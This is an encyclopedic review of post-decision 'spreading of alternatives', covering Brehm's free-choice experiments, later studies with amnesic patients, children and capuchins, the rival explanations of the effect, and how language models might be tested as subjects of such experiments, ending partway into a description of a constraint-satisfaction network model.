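# Spreading of alternatives after a choice: the psychology of post-decision preference change and its tests in language models

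## What spreading of alternatives is and how it is measured

Spreading of alternatives is a pattern in which people tend to rate an option higher after choosing it and lower after turning it down. Suppose a student rates a toaster and a desk lamp 6 each on a scale from 1 (not at all desirable) to 8 (extremely desirable). A researcher then tells her that she may keep one of them. She picks the toaster, and the researcher packs it up for her so that she has no doubt it is hers. A little later, with both products out of sight, she rates the toaster 7 and the lamp 5.

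The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced this procedure in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). In *Cognitive Dissonance*, an article for Scientific American, Leon Festinger (1962) recommended a home version in which a husband buys two presents his wife will like about equally, has her rate both, lets her choose one to keep, and then asks her to rate them again. The pattern interests economists as well as psychologists because it suggests that choosing something can make people prefer it, whereas the usual assumption is that preferences come first. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to look for the same pattern, or related ones, in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

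### The calculation

Psychologists call the experiment the free-choice paradigm. Its standard order is rate, choose, rate, and the quantity of interest is the spread. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, compute it as follows:

spread = (second rating of chosen option − first rating of chosen option) − (second rating of rejected option − first rating of rejected option)

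For the student this gives (7 − 6) − (5 − 6) = 1 − (−1) = 2. Because the lamp's change is subtracted, its fall adds to the spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, define the same number as the chosen option's lead after the choice minus its lead before, or (7 − 5) − (6 − 6) = 2. The two forms are equal by rearrangement, but the second makes it easier to see that spread measures only the change in the gap between the options. Different rating changes can produce the same value, as these invented cases show.

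| What happens | Chosen option | Rejected option | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratings move in opposite directions | 6 → 7 | 6 → 5 | 2 |
| Only the rejected option moves | 6 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 2 |
| Both fall, the rejected one further | 6 → 5 | 6 → 3 | 2 |
| Both rise equally | 6 → 7 | 6 → 7 | 0 |
| She takes the lower-rated option and the gap closes | 5 → 5.5 | 6 → 5.5 | 1 |

In the third case the student thinks less of her toaster than she did at first, and the spread is still 2. In the last case the spread is positive although the chosen option is never rated higher than the other. So it helps to see the two changes separately as well as their difference, which is how Brehm reported them.

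Some researchers use rankings instead of ratings. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) describes a common procedure in which people rank fifteen items, choose between the ones they ranked 7th and 9th, and then rank the items again. The spread is the number of places the chosen item climbs plus the number the rejected item drops. If someone chooses her 7th item and later ranks it 6th, while the rejected item drops from 9th to 11th, the spread is 1 + 2 = 3.

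Researchers average the spread over all participants, and they traditionally took a positive average as evidence that choosing had changed people's attitudes. Some studies include a control group whose members rate the options twice but never choose, so they have no chosen option to put into the formula. One common solution is to compute the change in the initially higher-rated option minus the change in the initially lower-rated one for everyone. Researchers then drop from the choice group anyone who picked the lower-rated option, about a quarter of participants on average. In both methods, a person's choice determines how, or whether, their ratings enter the result, which is the starting point of Chen and Risen's criticism of the paradigm.

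### Cognitive dissonance

The oldest explanation of spread comes from Festinger, who was Brehm's thesis adviser. His theory is about cognitions, which are anything a person knows or believes about the world, herself or her own behaviour. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, defines two cognitions as inconsistent if they bear on each other and the opposite of one follows from the other. After the student's choice, everything she knows in favour of the lamp or against the toaster fits badly with the knowledge that she took the toaster. Festinger called this relation dissonance and held that it motivates people much as hunger does, because it is uncomfortable and they try to reduce it. The student's choice is settled, but she can still change her opinion of the two products. She can persuade herself that the lamp's good points were never that good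 and that the toaster's faults hardly matter, or she can exaggerate the toaster's merits and the lamp's defects. Either way, she should come to like the toaster more and the lamp less.

The theory also implies that close choices should produce more spread than easy ones. If nine of ten equally weighted considerations favour the toaster and one favours the lamp, choosing the toaster leaves one consideration that conflicts with the choice. If the split is six to four, it leaves four. Brehm added that considerations the two options share create no dissonance, so a choice between two identical cars would create little or none, however hard the buyer finds it to decide. Close choices should therefore produce more spread only when the options are attractive for different reasons, as a toaster and a lamp are.

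Dissonance theory also covers other situations. In the best known, induced compliance, people argue for a view they do not hold, and researchers then measure their attitude to it. That experiment has no rejected option and so no spread, and its results do not automatically apply to free-choice experiments.

### Ratings, liking and discomfort

Writers often call all of this "the effect", a term that can cover three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the ratings move apart, which the student's 7 and 5 on the second sheet are enough to establish.

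To say that choosing the toaster changed how much she likes the two products is a further claim. Psychologists call such a change choice-induced preference change. Ratings can move apart without it, because a choice may reveal a preference that the first rating measured imprecisely (the selection artifact). Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies with designs meant to exclude the artifact, covering 2,191 people, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. A positive spread in the ordinary rate-choose-rate order does not provide the same support for preference change, because that order does not exclude the artifact.

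The strongest claim is that discomfort caused the change in liking. Vaidis and Bran (2019), in *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, point out that Festinger used "dissonance" for both the clash between cognitions and the unpleasant state it produces. They propose distinguishing the inconsistency, the state it evokes and what people do to regulate that state. Attitude change belongs to the last of these, and they consider it a logical error to infer the unpleasant state from it. The student might have revised her opinion without any unease. Under self-perception theory, for instance, people learn what they like partly by observing what they choose, which would also raise her rating of the toaster and lower her rating of the lamp.

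A spread of zero does not rule out discomfort, either. Someone who feels uneasy about giving up the lamp can tell herself that a household appliance is not worth fretting over, or that the choice was not really up to her, and leave both ratings at 6. To test the strongest claim, researchers would have to measure the discomfort itself, and Vaidis and Bran judged in 2019 that psychology still lacked a reliable way to do so.

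### Language models as subjects

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into token probabilities, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. If x is a token's logit and T is a setting called the temperature, then

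probability of token i = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Say that a researcher asks a model to rate the lamp, and that only two answers carry any weight, "6" with a logit of 2 and "7" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1 the model answers 6 about 73% of the time and 7 about 27% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the split 88 to 12, and raising it to 2 makes it 62 to 38. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be 6 every time. In practice even this is not fully reliable: Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that models served over the internet can still give different answers to the same question at that setting.

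Token probabilities contain more information than a single sampled answer. In the example at temperature 1, the probability-weighted rating is about 6.27, while one sampled answer would be either 6 or 7. With the probabilities, a researcher could detect a shift from 6.27 to 6.4 that one pair of sampled ratings would probably not show. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used the same formula to calculate a model's confidence in its answers. They sampled the answers at temperature 1, but for one model's confidence scores they set T to 3.3, the value at which its probabilities best matched how often it was right. So "temperature" in a paper may refer to how random the answers were or to how the researchers rescaled the scores afterwards.

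A model's context is the text it has available when it produces its next answer, including its own earlier answers. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes it as a kind of working memory, separate from the data the model was trained on. The maximum context for Anthropic's current flagship models is a million tokens, according to the company, far more than a session of rating household products would fill.

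A model normally retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, explains that by default the developer resends the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier answers. The developer can also write those earlier answers by hand. With an optional feature, the company stores the conversation instead, but the model still depends on that transcript. Some models also produce reasoning before they answer, and this can become part of the history.

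A model's earlier choice normally affects its later answers only as text in its context, because choosing doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. A line in the transcript in which the model picked the toaster can influence the second rating, but the choice can have no influence if the researcher asks for that rating in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains nothing of the earlier ratings or choice.

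A researcher can start a model from the same transcript a thousand times, let it choose in half of the runs and not in the others, or write in the opposite choice, and see how the ratings change, whereas a person cannot be returned to the moment before they chose. The researcher can also measure a model's first judgement without leaving it any memory of that judgement. Kumaran and colleagues, who note that this is impossible with human participants, recorded a model's confidence in its first answer, then either left that answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx" before asking again.

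The same property makes a model a strange subject for this experiment. When the student rates the lamp a second time, psychologists hope to learn how much she likes it, which is something that lasts between ratings. With a model whose parameters stay fixed, only the transcript carries over, and it can change the ratings for reasons that have little to do with liking. A text in which someone picks a toaster probably continues more often with praise for the toaster than with regret about the lamp, and a program trained to continue text could reproduce that pattern. The transcript also contains the earlier ratings, so the model might just repeat 6 and 6, which would hide a shift that the choice would otherwise have caused.

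Human and model studies also differ in what counts as a participant and as a choice. A thousand runs of one model are closer to one person answering a thousand times than to a thousand people, so they are weak evidence about whether another model would behave the same way. Festinger's account concerns decisions that a person regards as irrevocable. A student who chooses a toaster over a lamp takes home the toaster and gives up the lamp, whereas a model that names an option in a conversation usually gains and loses nothing by it, unless the experimenter has built some consequence into the task.

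## Brehm's 1956 experiment and the evidence that followed it

Brehm's subjects were 225 female students, mostly in their second year, from introductory psychology classes at the University of Minnesota. To convince each student that a real product was at stake, the experimenter told her that the study was contract work for several manufacturers, that he and the professor in charge were profiting substantially from it, and that she would receive one of the products as payment.

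The eight products were a coffee-maker, a sandwich grill, a toaster, a desk lamp, a portable radio, a stopwatch, a book of art reproductions and a silk-screen print, and sold for about $15 to $30 each. The student could inspect them for as long as she liked, usually about 15 minutes. She rated each one by marking a line with eight evenly spaced points, and Brehm read her marks to the nearest tenth, from 1.0 to 8.0. "Desirability" was to include how much she needed such an article as well as its looks and quality.

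The experimenter then explained that there were not enough of the popular products for everyone, so she would have to choose between two picked at random. He pretended to look the pair up in a schedule but selected it from her ratings. One product was always well liked, with a rating of about 5, 6 or 7. In a close choice the other was about one point lower on average, so the two were usually not tied. In an easy choice it was two or three points lower.

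After the choice, every student read four short research reports that Brehm had made up. Each report listed two or three good and two or three bad points about one product. For about half of the students, the reports covered the two products they had chosen between. Brehm expected these students to show more spread, because the reports gave them new material to justify the choice.

The experimenter then asked for a second set of ratings, saying that the manufacturers wanted to know how opinions change once a shopper has left the store. He handed out the scales one at a time instead of on a single sheet, to make it harder for students to repeat their first marks from memory. At the end he explained the deception, including that nobody would keep her product, and only two or three students resented it.

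A comparison group of 30 students made no choice. Each student received a product, supposedly allotted at random, that she had rated about as highly as the students who chose had rated the better product in their pair.

### What happened to the ratings

A product with a very high first rating tends to get a somewhat lower second one, because part of any extreme rating is chance. Brehm estimated this drift from the products that were not part of a choice or a gift, and subtracted it. The table gives his corrected averages.

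| Group | Students | Chosen or given item | Rejected item | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close choice, reports on other products | 27 | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Easy choice, reports on other products | 33 | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close choice, reports on the two options | 27 | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Easy choice, reports on the two options | 30 | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Gift, with a report on it | 30 | 0.00 | – | – |

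The spread was statistically significant in every group of choosers except the fourth. In the first group, most of it came from a drop in the rejected product's rating, and the rise in the chosen product's rating was too small to distinguish from zero.

The correction makes a large difference to the results for the chosen products. In the third group, students' uncorrected ratings of the product they had picked hardly moved (−0.04), but Brehm counted this as a rise of 0.38 because the expected fall was 0.42. Ratings in the gift group fell by 0.40, which he counted as zero because it matched the expected fall. The fall in the rejected products after close choices is better supported, since the uncorrected ratings fell by about two thirds of a point in both groups.

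The comparison of close and easy choices tested Festinger's prediction that a closer choice leaves more dissonance to reduce. Close choices produced more spread, but the difference was significant only among students who had read about their two options (0.79 against 0.11). Among the others, the difference (0.92 against 0.62) could have been due to chance. The reports didn't have the predicted effect, since students who had read about their own two options showed, if anything, less spread than the others.

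Brehm included the gift group to rule out ownership as an explanation. People may come to like a thing more simply because it is theirs, but then the gift's rating should have risen too, and it did not. In any case, ownership could not explain why ratings of the rejected products fell.

Brehm also considered whether people change their ratings to escape the conflict of a hard decision, rather than to justify a decision they have already made. He had some evidence on this because thirty students had accidentally been offered two similar products, such as the toaster and the grill, and he analysed them separately. Among students with a close choice, 88% of those choosing between similar products reported some conflict, compared with 63% of those choosing between dissimilar ones. If conflict were the cause, the similar products should have produced more spread. But only three of the 11 students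 with a close choice between similar products (27%) changed their ratings in the expected direction, against 59% of those choosing between dissimilar ones. This fits dissonance theory, in which considerations that two options share create no dissonance, but 11 students is a small sample.

Another 48 students, about a quarter of those who made a choice, took the product they had rated lower, and Brehm left them out of the main analysis. He reported that including them would not have changed the main results.

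### Minutes, weeks and years

Brehm's students gave their second ratings at only one point after the choice. In 1964 the psychologist Elaine Walster varied the delay, using a choice between jobs. Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012) summarise her results in *When Flexibility Is Stable*. Immediately after the choice, the ratings had not changed. After 4 minutes the chosen job's rating had fallen and the rejected job's had risen. After 15 minutes the usual spread had appeared, and after 90 minutes it was gone. Walster attributed the reversal at 4 minutes to regret. Festinger had by then added such a phase to his theory, in which people briefly find the rejected option more attractive just after deciding and only later begin to justify their choice.

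Frey, Kumpf and colleagues (1984), in *Re-evaluation of decision alternatives dependent upon the reversibility of a decision*, looked for the same phase and did not find it. Their participants were 183 high-school students in Mannheim, aged 15 to 19, who rated eight non-fiction paperbacks from 0 to 135 and then chose between their third and fourth favourites. The researchers told half the students that they could exchange the book within three days, and the other half that they could not. Different students gave their second ratings after 30 seconds, 3 minutes, 10 minutes or 30 minutes. The average spread was as follows.

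| Time since the choice | Exchange allowed | Exchange impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 3 minutes | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 minutes | 14.6 | 9.7 |
| 30 minutes | 3.0 | 29.7 |

The spread was positive in all eight groups. Dissonance theory predicts less spread when a decision can be undone, because people have less need to reconcile themselves to the outcome. The results matched this prediction only at 30 minutes. At the three earlier points, the students who could exchange their book showed more spread than those who could not. Each group had only 22 to 24 students.

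Frey and colleagues suggested several reasons why they found no regret. It might have appeared and faded between 30 seconds and 3 minutes. Walster's participants also had nothing to do, whereas the Mannheim students worked on other tasks and may have had little time to think about their choice. Frey and colleagues also noted that very few studies in 25 years had reported regret, and suggested that those results might be due to chance. The later results of the two experiments differed too, with the spread after a final decision largest at 30 minutes in Mannheim but gone by 90 minutes in Walster's study.

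Over longer periods the results are just as mixed. Coppin and colleagues describe an experiment by Gilbert and Ebert in which people who could not swap the art print they had picked still liked it more 11 days later. But Ritov found that people were less satisfied with a small gift they had chosen six to eight weeks earlier. Vroom and Deci found that graduates' opinion of the organisation they had joined fell during the first year and stayed low. These results concern only the chosen option, so they cannot show whether a spread persisted. Graduates also learn a good deal about an employer in a year, and disappointment with the job could easily outweigh any increase in liking from having chosen it.

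### Japan and North America

In 1997 Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman compared Canadian and Japanese participants who chose between music CDs. The Canadians showed the usual spread and the Japanese did not, which suggested that the effect might depend on culture.

Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues complicated this in 2004. Their Japanese participants did show spread if they were first reminded of other people, for example by a questionnaire about other people's preferences or a picture of schematic faces. European Americans showed it with or without these cues. Kitayama proposed that people justify a choice when it threatens something their culture values in a person. This would be competence as a decision-maker for North Americans and how others regard them for Japanese participants. On this account, the Japanese participants in the earlier study were able to justify their choices but had little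 reason to.

### People with amnesia

Both main explanations of spread seem to require memory. A person has to remember choosing in order to feel uneasy about the choice and trace the unease back to it. Self-perception theory also assumes that people remember what they chose. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested this assumption in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* with 12 patients who had great difficulty forming new conscious memories. Six had damage to the medial temporal lobe, a brain region that includes the hippocampus, and six had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by long-term heavy drinking. The patients' average IQ was normal. The 12 control participants had no amnesia and were of similar age and education.

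Everyone ranked two sets of 15 small art prints, one by Monet and one by Aboriginal artists. They then spent three minutes naming American cities that began with given letters, which was enough to make the patients forget the rankings. Next, they made six choices between two pairs of prints, pointing each time to the pair they would rather hang at home. Only the fourth choice counted, and it was between the prints a person had ranked 4th and 10th and those they had ranked 6th and 12th in the same set. After another round of naming cities, everyone ranked both sets again according to how they felt "right now".

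The patients moved the prints they had selected up by an average of 1.13 places and the ones they had rejected down by 1.20, a spread of 2.33. The control participants moved theirs up by 0.86 and down by 1.12, a spread of 1.98. In the other set, where participants made no such choice, prints with the same starting ranks showed almost no spread (−0.15 for the patients and 0.08 for the controls).

To test memory, the researchers then showed each person the 15 prints and asked which four had appeared in the choice. Patients got 25% right and controls 33%, where guessing would give 27%. The two groups differed in a second test, which asked whether each print they had correctly picked out was one they had selected or rejected. Controls were right 91% of the time and patients 44%, which is no better than chance. People who remembered more did not show more spread, and among the controls, those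 who recognised fewer of the prints changed their rankings more.

This is good evidence that the spread can occur even if people do not remember their choice at the time of the second ranking. It also makes it unlikely that people adjust their answers just to look consistent to the experimenter, because the patients no longer knew what they had chosen. But with 12 people in each group, the study could not establish that the spread was equally large with and without amnesia.

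It also leaves open when the change happened. Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that the patients might have revised their opinions while choosing, when they still remembered the prints. A second experiment addressed this with 32 Harvard undergraduates. Half of them had to count low-pitched tones while they chose and re-ranked, which left little attention for reasoning about the choice. Their spread was 1.35, compared with 1.32 for the students who could ignore the tones. Counting did impair memory, since those students identified only 35% of the prints from the choice, against 67% for the others. The researchers concluded that the change is relatively automatic, though it may need minimal attention.

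Later studies conflict on whether people must remember a choice for it to change their preferences. Coppin and colleagues had healthy students choose between odours and found the usual changes in ratings even for choices the students had forgotten, both on the same day and a week later. But *Cognitive dissonance: our past choices may affect our current value system* (Paris Brain Institute, 2017) reports research by Mariam Chammat, Lionel Naccache and their collaborators in which past choices altered preferences only when people remembered them.

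### Children and monkeys

Some psychologists hold that dissonance threatens a person's view of herself as sensible and competent. If so, the effect should be weak or absent in anyone without a developed self-concept. In *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) tested this prediction with 30 four-year-olds and six capuchin monkeys.

Monkeys cannot fill in a rating scale, so the team replaced the second rating with a second choice. They looked for three items, A, B and C, that a child or monkey seemed to like equally. The subject chose between A and B, and then between the rejected item and C. If rejecting an item makes it less attractive, the subject should now prefer C. This test measures only whether the rejected item becomes less attractive, not whether the chosen one becomes more so.

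The children rated foam stickers by matching them to a row of six faces, from a straight mouth to a broad smile, and the team grouped stickers matched to the same face. Half of the children chose between two stickers from a group, A and B, and then between the one they had rejected and a third, C. For the other half, the experimenter gave them A or B at random, and they then chose between the withheld sticker and C. Children who had rejected a sticker themselves chose C over it 63.0% of the time. Children from whom the experimenter had withheld the sticker chose C 47.2% of the time, close to an even split. The difference only just reached the conventional threshold for significance (p = .05).

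The monkeys were offered M&M's of different colours. The researchers timed how quickly each monkey fetched a colour, over 20 trials, and treated three colours as equally liked if the times did not differ significantly. In a choice session, the monkey took one of two sweets from a tray and then made ten choices between the rejected colour and the third colour. In a no-choice session, the experimenter blocked one of the two openings to the tray so the monkey could reach only one sweet. Every monkey did two sessions of each kind.

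The monkeys took C in 60.0% of trials after rejecting a colour themselves, and in 38.3% after the experimenter had kept it from them. That gap of almost 22 points is larger than the children's, but over half of it comes from the no-choice sessions, in which the monkeys preferred the withheld colour. Egan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the monkeys saw the experimenter keep one sweet and took it to be the better one. In the choice sessions alone, the monkeys took C 10 points more often than an even split would predict, a figure based on only 12 initial choices, two by each of six animals.

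Egan and colleagues argued that the effect doesn't require language or a complex sense of self, and that it requires little experience of making decisions. They wrote that either the process is simpler than many psychologists had thought, or monkeys and small children have a richer inner life than people usually assume. Together with the amnesia study, the experiment encouraged the view that preference change after a choice is basic and largely automatic.

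### Choices that people made for themselves

In nearly all of these studies, the participants' own tastes decided which option counted as chosen, so the choice may simply have revealed a preference that was already there (the selection artifact). One exception is *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* (Egan, Bloom and Santos, 2009), in which children and capuchins chose blind. A comparison group that receives a gift or makes no choice does not solve the problem, because nobody in it has sorted the items by preference. In 2010, Chen and Risen argued that all findings from the free-choice paradigm were inconclusive because of the selection artifact. Izuma and Murayama list the amnesia, child and monkey experiments among the studies that used this paradigm.

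## How psychologists explained the effect

Most explanations of spread date from before 2010 and assume that the ratings reflect a real change. They differ on what causes the change and whether it happens before or after the decision. They often predict the same ratings in the classic experiments, so researchers need situations where the predictions differ to tell them apart. This overlap is one reason Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, turned three of the explanations into instructions for language-model agents.

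### Discomfort after the decision

Festinger proposed that after choosing, the student revises her opinion of the two products to relieve her discomfort at having given up the lamp. If discomfort causes this change, reducing the discomfort should reduce the change, even though the inconsistency between liking the lamp and giving it up remains.

Shultz and Lepper's *Consonance Network Simulations of Arousal Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance* describes a 1978 experiment in which Cooper, Zanna and Taves used drugs to test the role of arousal. Participants wrote an essay in favour of pardoning former President Richard Nixon, which nearly all of them opposed. Each had just taken a pill that the experimenters called a harmless placebo, but some pills contained a sedative (phenobarbital) or a stimulant (amphetamine). In the placebo group, people who had a real choice about writing the essay moved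 further towards its position than people who had little choice. The sedative almost eliminated this shift. The stimulant made it larger, and even people with little choice changed their attitudes.

This is good evidence that arousal matters in induced compliance, though not necessarily in free-choice experiments. A sedative may also do more than reduce unease. Psychologists disagree about how well studies have measured the discomfort. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, considers the discomfort well established, citing self-reports, physiological measures and brain imaging, but Vaidis and Bran (2019) judged that the field lacked a reliable measure.

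### Threats to the self

Elliot Aronson narrowed Festinger's theory by proposing that the choice has to clash with something the student firmly expects of herself. She expects to make sensible decisions, and every good point of the lamp is a sign that she may have chosen badly. By deciding that the lamp was never much good, she protects her view of herself. On this account, an inconsistency with no bearing on her competence or morals should have little effect. People who expect to choose badly should also show less spread than people who trust their own judgement, because a poor choice would not surprise them. The experiments with four-year-olds and capuchins count against this account if their results are sound.

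Claude Steele agreed that self-image is at stake, but thought that people mainly want to feel good and capable overall, and don't need to resolve the particular inconsistency if they can restore that feeling another way. His theory, called self-affirmation, therefore predicts that reminding people of a value they care about will reduce spread, even if the value has nothing to do with the choice.

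Shultz and Lepper (2000), in *Simulation of Self-affirmation Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, describe his test. Participants rated and ranked ten music albums, then chose to keep either their fifth- or sixth-ranked album. Half of the participants had strong scientific values and saw a lab coat as a symbol of those values. Half of these participants and half of the others then wore a lab coat for the rest of the experiment, including when they rated the albums again. The science-minded participants in lab coats showed less spread than the other three groups, which showed the usual pattern.

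The selection artifact does not easily explain this difference, because all four groups rated, chose and rated again in the same way. But the result doesn't show whether Steele or Festinger was right. Festinger had always held that unimportant inconsistencies cause little dissonance, and someone who has just been reminded of her deepest values may care less about a record.

### Inferring one's own preferences

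Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains spread without appealing to conflict or discomfort. Bem assumed that people cannot directly observe what causes their behaviour, so they work out their own attitudes much as an observer would. Under this theory, a stranger who knew only about the student's choice should reach the same conclusion about her tastes as she does. A sedative should make little difference to the spread if she can still think about what she did.

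Some experiments support Bem's starting assumption. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes one in which people tasted jams and picked a favourite. The experimenters secretly switched the jams, and participants then justified a choice they had not made. This shows that people can give reasons for a choice without consulting whatever caused it, but not that they always do.

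Cushman accepts much of this but objects that Bem's theory covers only what people believe about their preferences. People also pick the chosen item more often in later choices, which suggests to Cushman that the preferences themselves have changed. This is not decisive on its own, since someone who had preferred the toaster all along would also keep picking it.

### Learning from a past action

Festinger and Bem described how people come to justify their choices, but neither explained why minds would have evolved to do this. Inferring a preference from an action looks like a mistake. The student is supposed to take the toaster because she likes it, so taking it should give her no new reason to like it.

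Cushman argues that people often learn something useful when they adopt beliefs that would have made their past actions sensible. This is because instincts, habits and social norms guide behaviour as well as reasoning, and they contain useful information that a person may never have put into words. In Cushman's example, an infant backs away from a drop by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then adopts that belief to explain the action, the belief is true and will help with later decisions. Similarly, a pregnant woman in Fiji may avoid certain seafood only because of a taboo. If she concludes that the seafood must be dangerous, she can work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby either.

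Cushman calls such a belief a useful fiction. It is false as an account of why the person acted, but it may be true of the world. Unlike Bem, who held that people are trying to explain their behaviour, Cushman argues that they construct new beliefs and desires and then adopt them.

The logic roughly follows Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose the student thinks that the toaster and the lamp are equally likely to suit her, and that her gut reactions pick the better product 70% of the time. If a gut reaction led her to the toaster, she should be 70% confident that it suits her better. If she tossed a coin, she has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. She has also learned nothing if she chose by carefully reviewing what she already believed, because the choice reflects only those beliefs. Counting it as new evidence would make her overconfident.

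So the argument works best for choices that people make by feel. The habit fails when people change their preferences after a random choice, or after one they only think they made. Cushman accepts that it can fail in particular cases and claims only that it is useful on average.

In a commentary on the article, Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalising sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. A student who overrates her toaster and forgets about the lamp may be happier and waste less time on regret, although she has learned nothing true about either.

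### Getting ready to act

Eddie Harmon-Jones suggested that dissonance reduction helps people act on their decisions, even if they learn nothing from it. In his action-based model, conflicting thoughts are a problem because they pull a person towards conflicting actions. A student who chose the toaster but keeps thinking about the lamp will be slower to take the toaster home and use it. The conflict feels unpleasant, which prompts her to resolve it. Once she sees the toaster as clearly better, she can carry out her decision without wavering.

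Coming to prefer the chosen product more strongly would help a person act on her decision even if the two products were equally good. This model implies that spread should be larger when people are planning how to carry out a decision than when they have nothing left to do. Festinger's original theory gives no particular reason to expect this difference.

### Reconsidering the options before choosing

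Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, allow that dissonance reduction might have benefits of this kind, but they propose that much of the change happens before the choice. At first, the student has only a quick and uncertain impression of each product. If the two seem about equally good, she is not confident enough to choose, so she thinks harder. She remembers that her desk is badly lit, or that she rarely eats toast, and her impressions shift. She chooses once one product is far enough ahead, so her second ratings reflect a spread that already existed when she chose.

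Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, put this into mathematical form. In their model, a person invests the amount of mental effort that best balances the expected gain in confidence against the cost of thinking. Effort makes the value estimates more precise and also moves them, in a direction that nobody can predict beforehand. If z is the effort, γ is how strongly effort moves the estimates, and Δ is the initial gap between the options, then

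expected spread = 2 × √(γz / π) × exp(−Δ² / (4γz))

If γz is 1, the expected spread is about 1.13 points for two products that start out tied and about 0.42 for two that start two points apart. The average spread is positive even though each estimate is as likely to fall as to rise, because the person picks whichever option is ahead at the end, and that option has usually gained on the other.

The selection artifact works in a similar way, except that the student's liking stays the same and only the ratings are imprecise. In this model, her liking has actually changed by the time she chooses. Whether to call the change choice-induced depends on whether deliberating counts as part of choosing.

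Lee and Daunizeau looked for predictions that would distinguish their account from dissonance reduction. If people think harder when they are unsure, spread should be larger for items whose value they were uncertain about. It should also be larger for choices they end up confident in, because confidence is a sign that the values have moved apart. They interpret dissonance theory as suggesting the opposite in both cases, since people who feel uneasy about a choice should have the most to justify.

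In a 2020 experiment, 65 people rated 108 sweet snacks and said how certain they were of each rating. They then chose between pairs of snacks, reported their confidence in each choice, and rated everything again. As predicted, spread was smaller when people had been more certain of their first ratings, though this relation was weak (standardised coefficient −0.07), and larger when they were more confident in the choice (0.20).

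These results are less decisive than they look. Another 58 people gave both ratings before choosing, so the choice could not have influenced their ratings. Confidence predicted spread in this group too, with a coefficient only 0.04 lower, and the relation between certainty and spread did not differ significantly between the groups. People also reported their confidence after choosing, when they may already have talked themselves into liking their choice. Lee and Daunizeau reply that this cannot explain the result for certainty, which people reported before choosing, but the certainty result is the weaker of the two. They also acknowledge that nobody had previously stated the predictions they attribute to dissonance theory.

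Slower choices were followed by slightly less spread, although one might expect longer deliberation to change people's minds more. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that people can vary in how hard they think, as well as how long, and that some choices take a long time because the options' values don't move apart.

The 2021 experiment tested the mathematical model on 41 people choosing between foods. The model used only response times and reported effort, and it predicted the spread on individual choices better than chance. This supports a link between effort and spread, but does not show that all of the change occurs before the decision. Lee and Daunizeau accept that preferences may change both before and after it. Brain-imaging studies also suggest that change begins during deliberation, but that conclusion is reliable only if their designs exclude the artifact.

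### A network that produces spread

In *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, Shultz and Lepper (1996) showed that a simple computer model, which they called the consonance model, could reproduce the main findings of dissonance research. Constraint satisfaction means finding the state that best fits many conditions at once, when each is desirable but none is essential.

The model is a small network of units, each with a level of activation. In a free-choice experiment, the network represents three cognitions: the evaluation of the chosen option, the evaluation of the rejected option, and the decision. Each cognition has a positive and a negative unit, and its value is the difference between their activations. Units are joined by excitatory links, which have positive weights and let activity in one unit raise activity in another, and inhibitory links, which have negative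 weights and lower it. The chosen option and the decision support each other, while the two options inhibit each other because only one can be chosen.

Consonance measures how well the activations fit the links:

consonance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between them. Two active units add to consonance if their link is excitatory and subtract from it if the link is inhibitory. Shultz and Lepper define dissonance as negative consonance divided by the number of relations between cognitions, excluding each unit's link to itself.

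The program repeatedly picks units at random and updates them. It first works out each unit's net input:

netᵢ = resistᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

It then changes the activation as follows:

- If netᵢ is zero or more, new aᵢ = aᵢ + netᵢ × (ceiling − aᵢ)
- If netᵢ is negative, new aᵢ = aᵢ + netᵢ × (aᵢ − floor)

The floor is 0, and the ceiling is 1 for positive units and 0.5 for negative ones. A higher "resist" value makes a unit easier to change, despite the name. The value is 0.5 for the evaluations and 0.01 for the decision, because a person can revise an opinion more easily than they can undo a choice. Each unit also has a link of −0.5 to itself, which limits its growth.

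This example uses the starting values from Shultz and Lepper's 2000 paper in a simplified network. The network has only the three positive units, keeps the decision fixed at 0.5, and updates both evaluations together in each cycle. The toaster starts at 0.3 and the lamp at 0.2. The toaster's link to the decision has a weight of 0.5, and its link to the lamp has a weight of −0.5.

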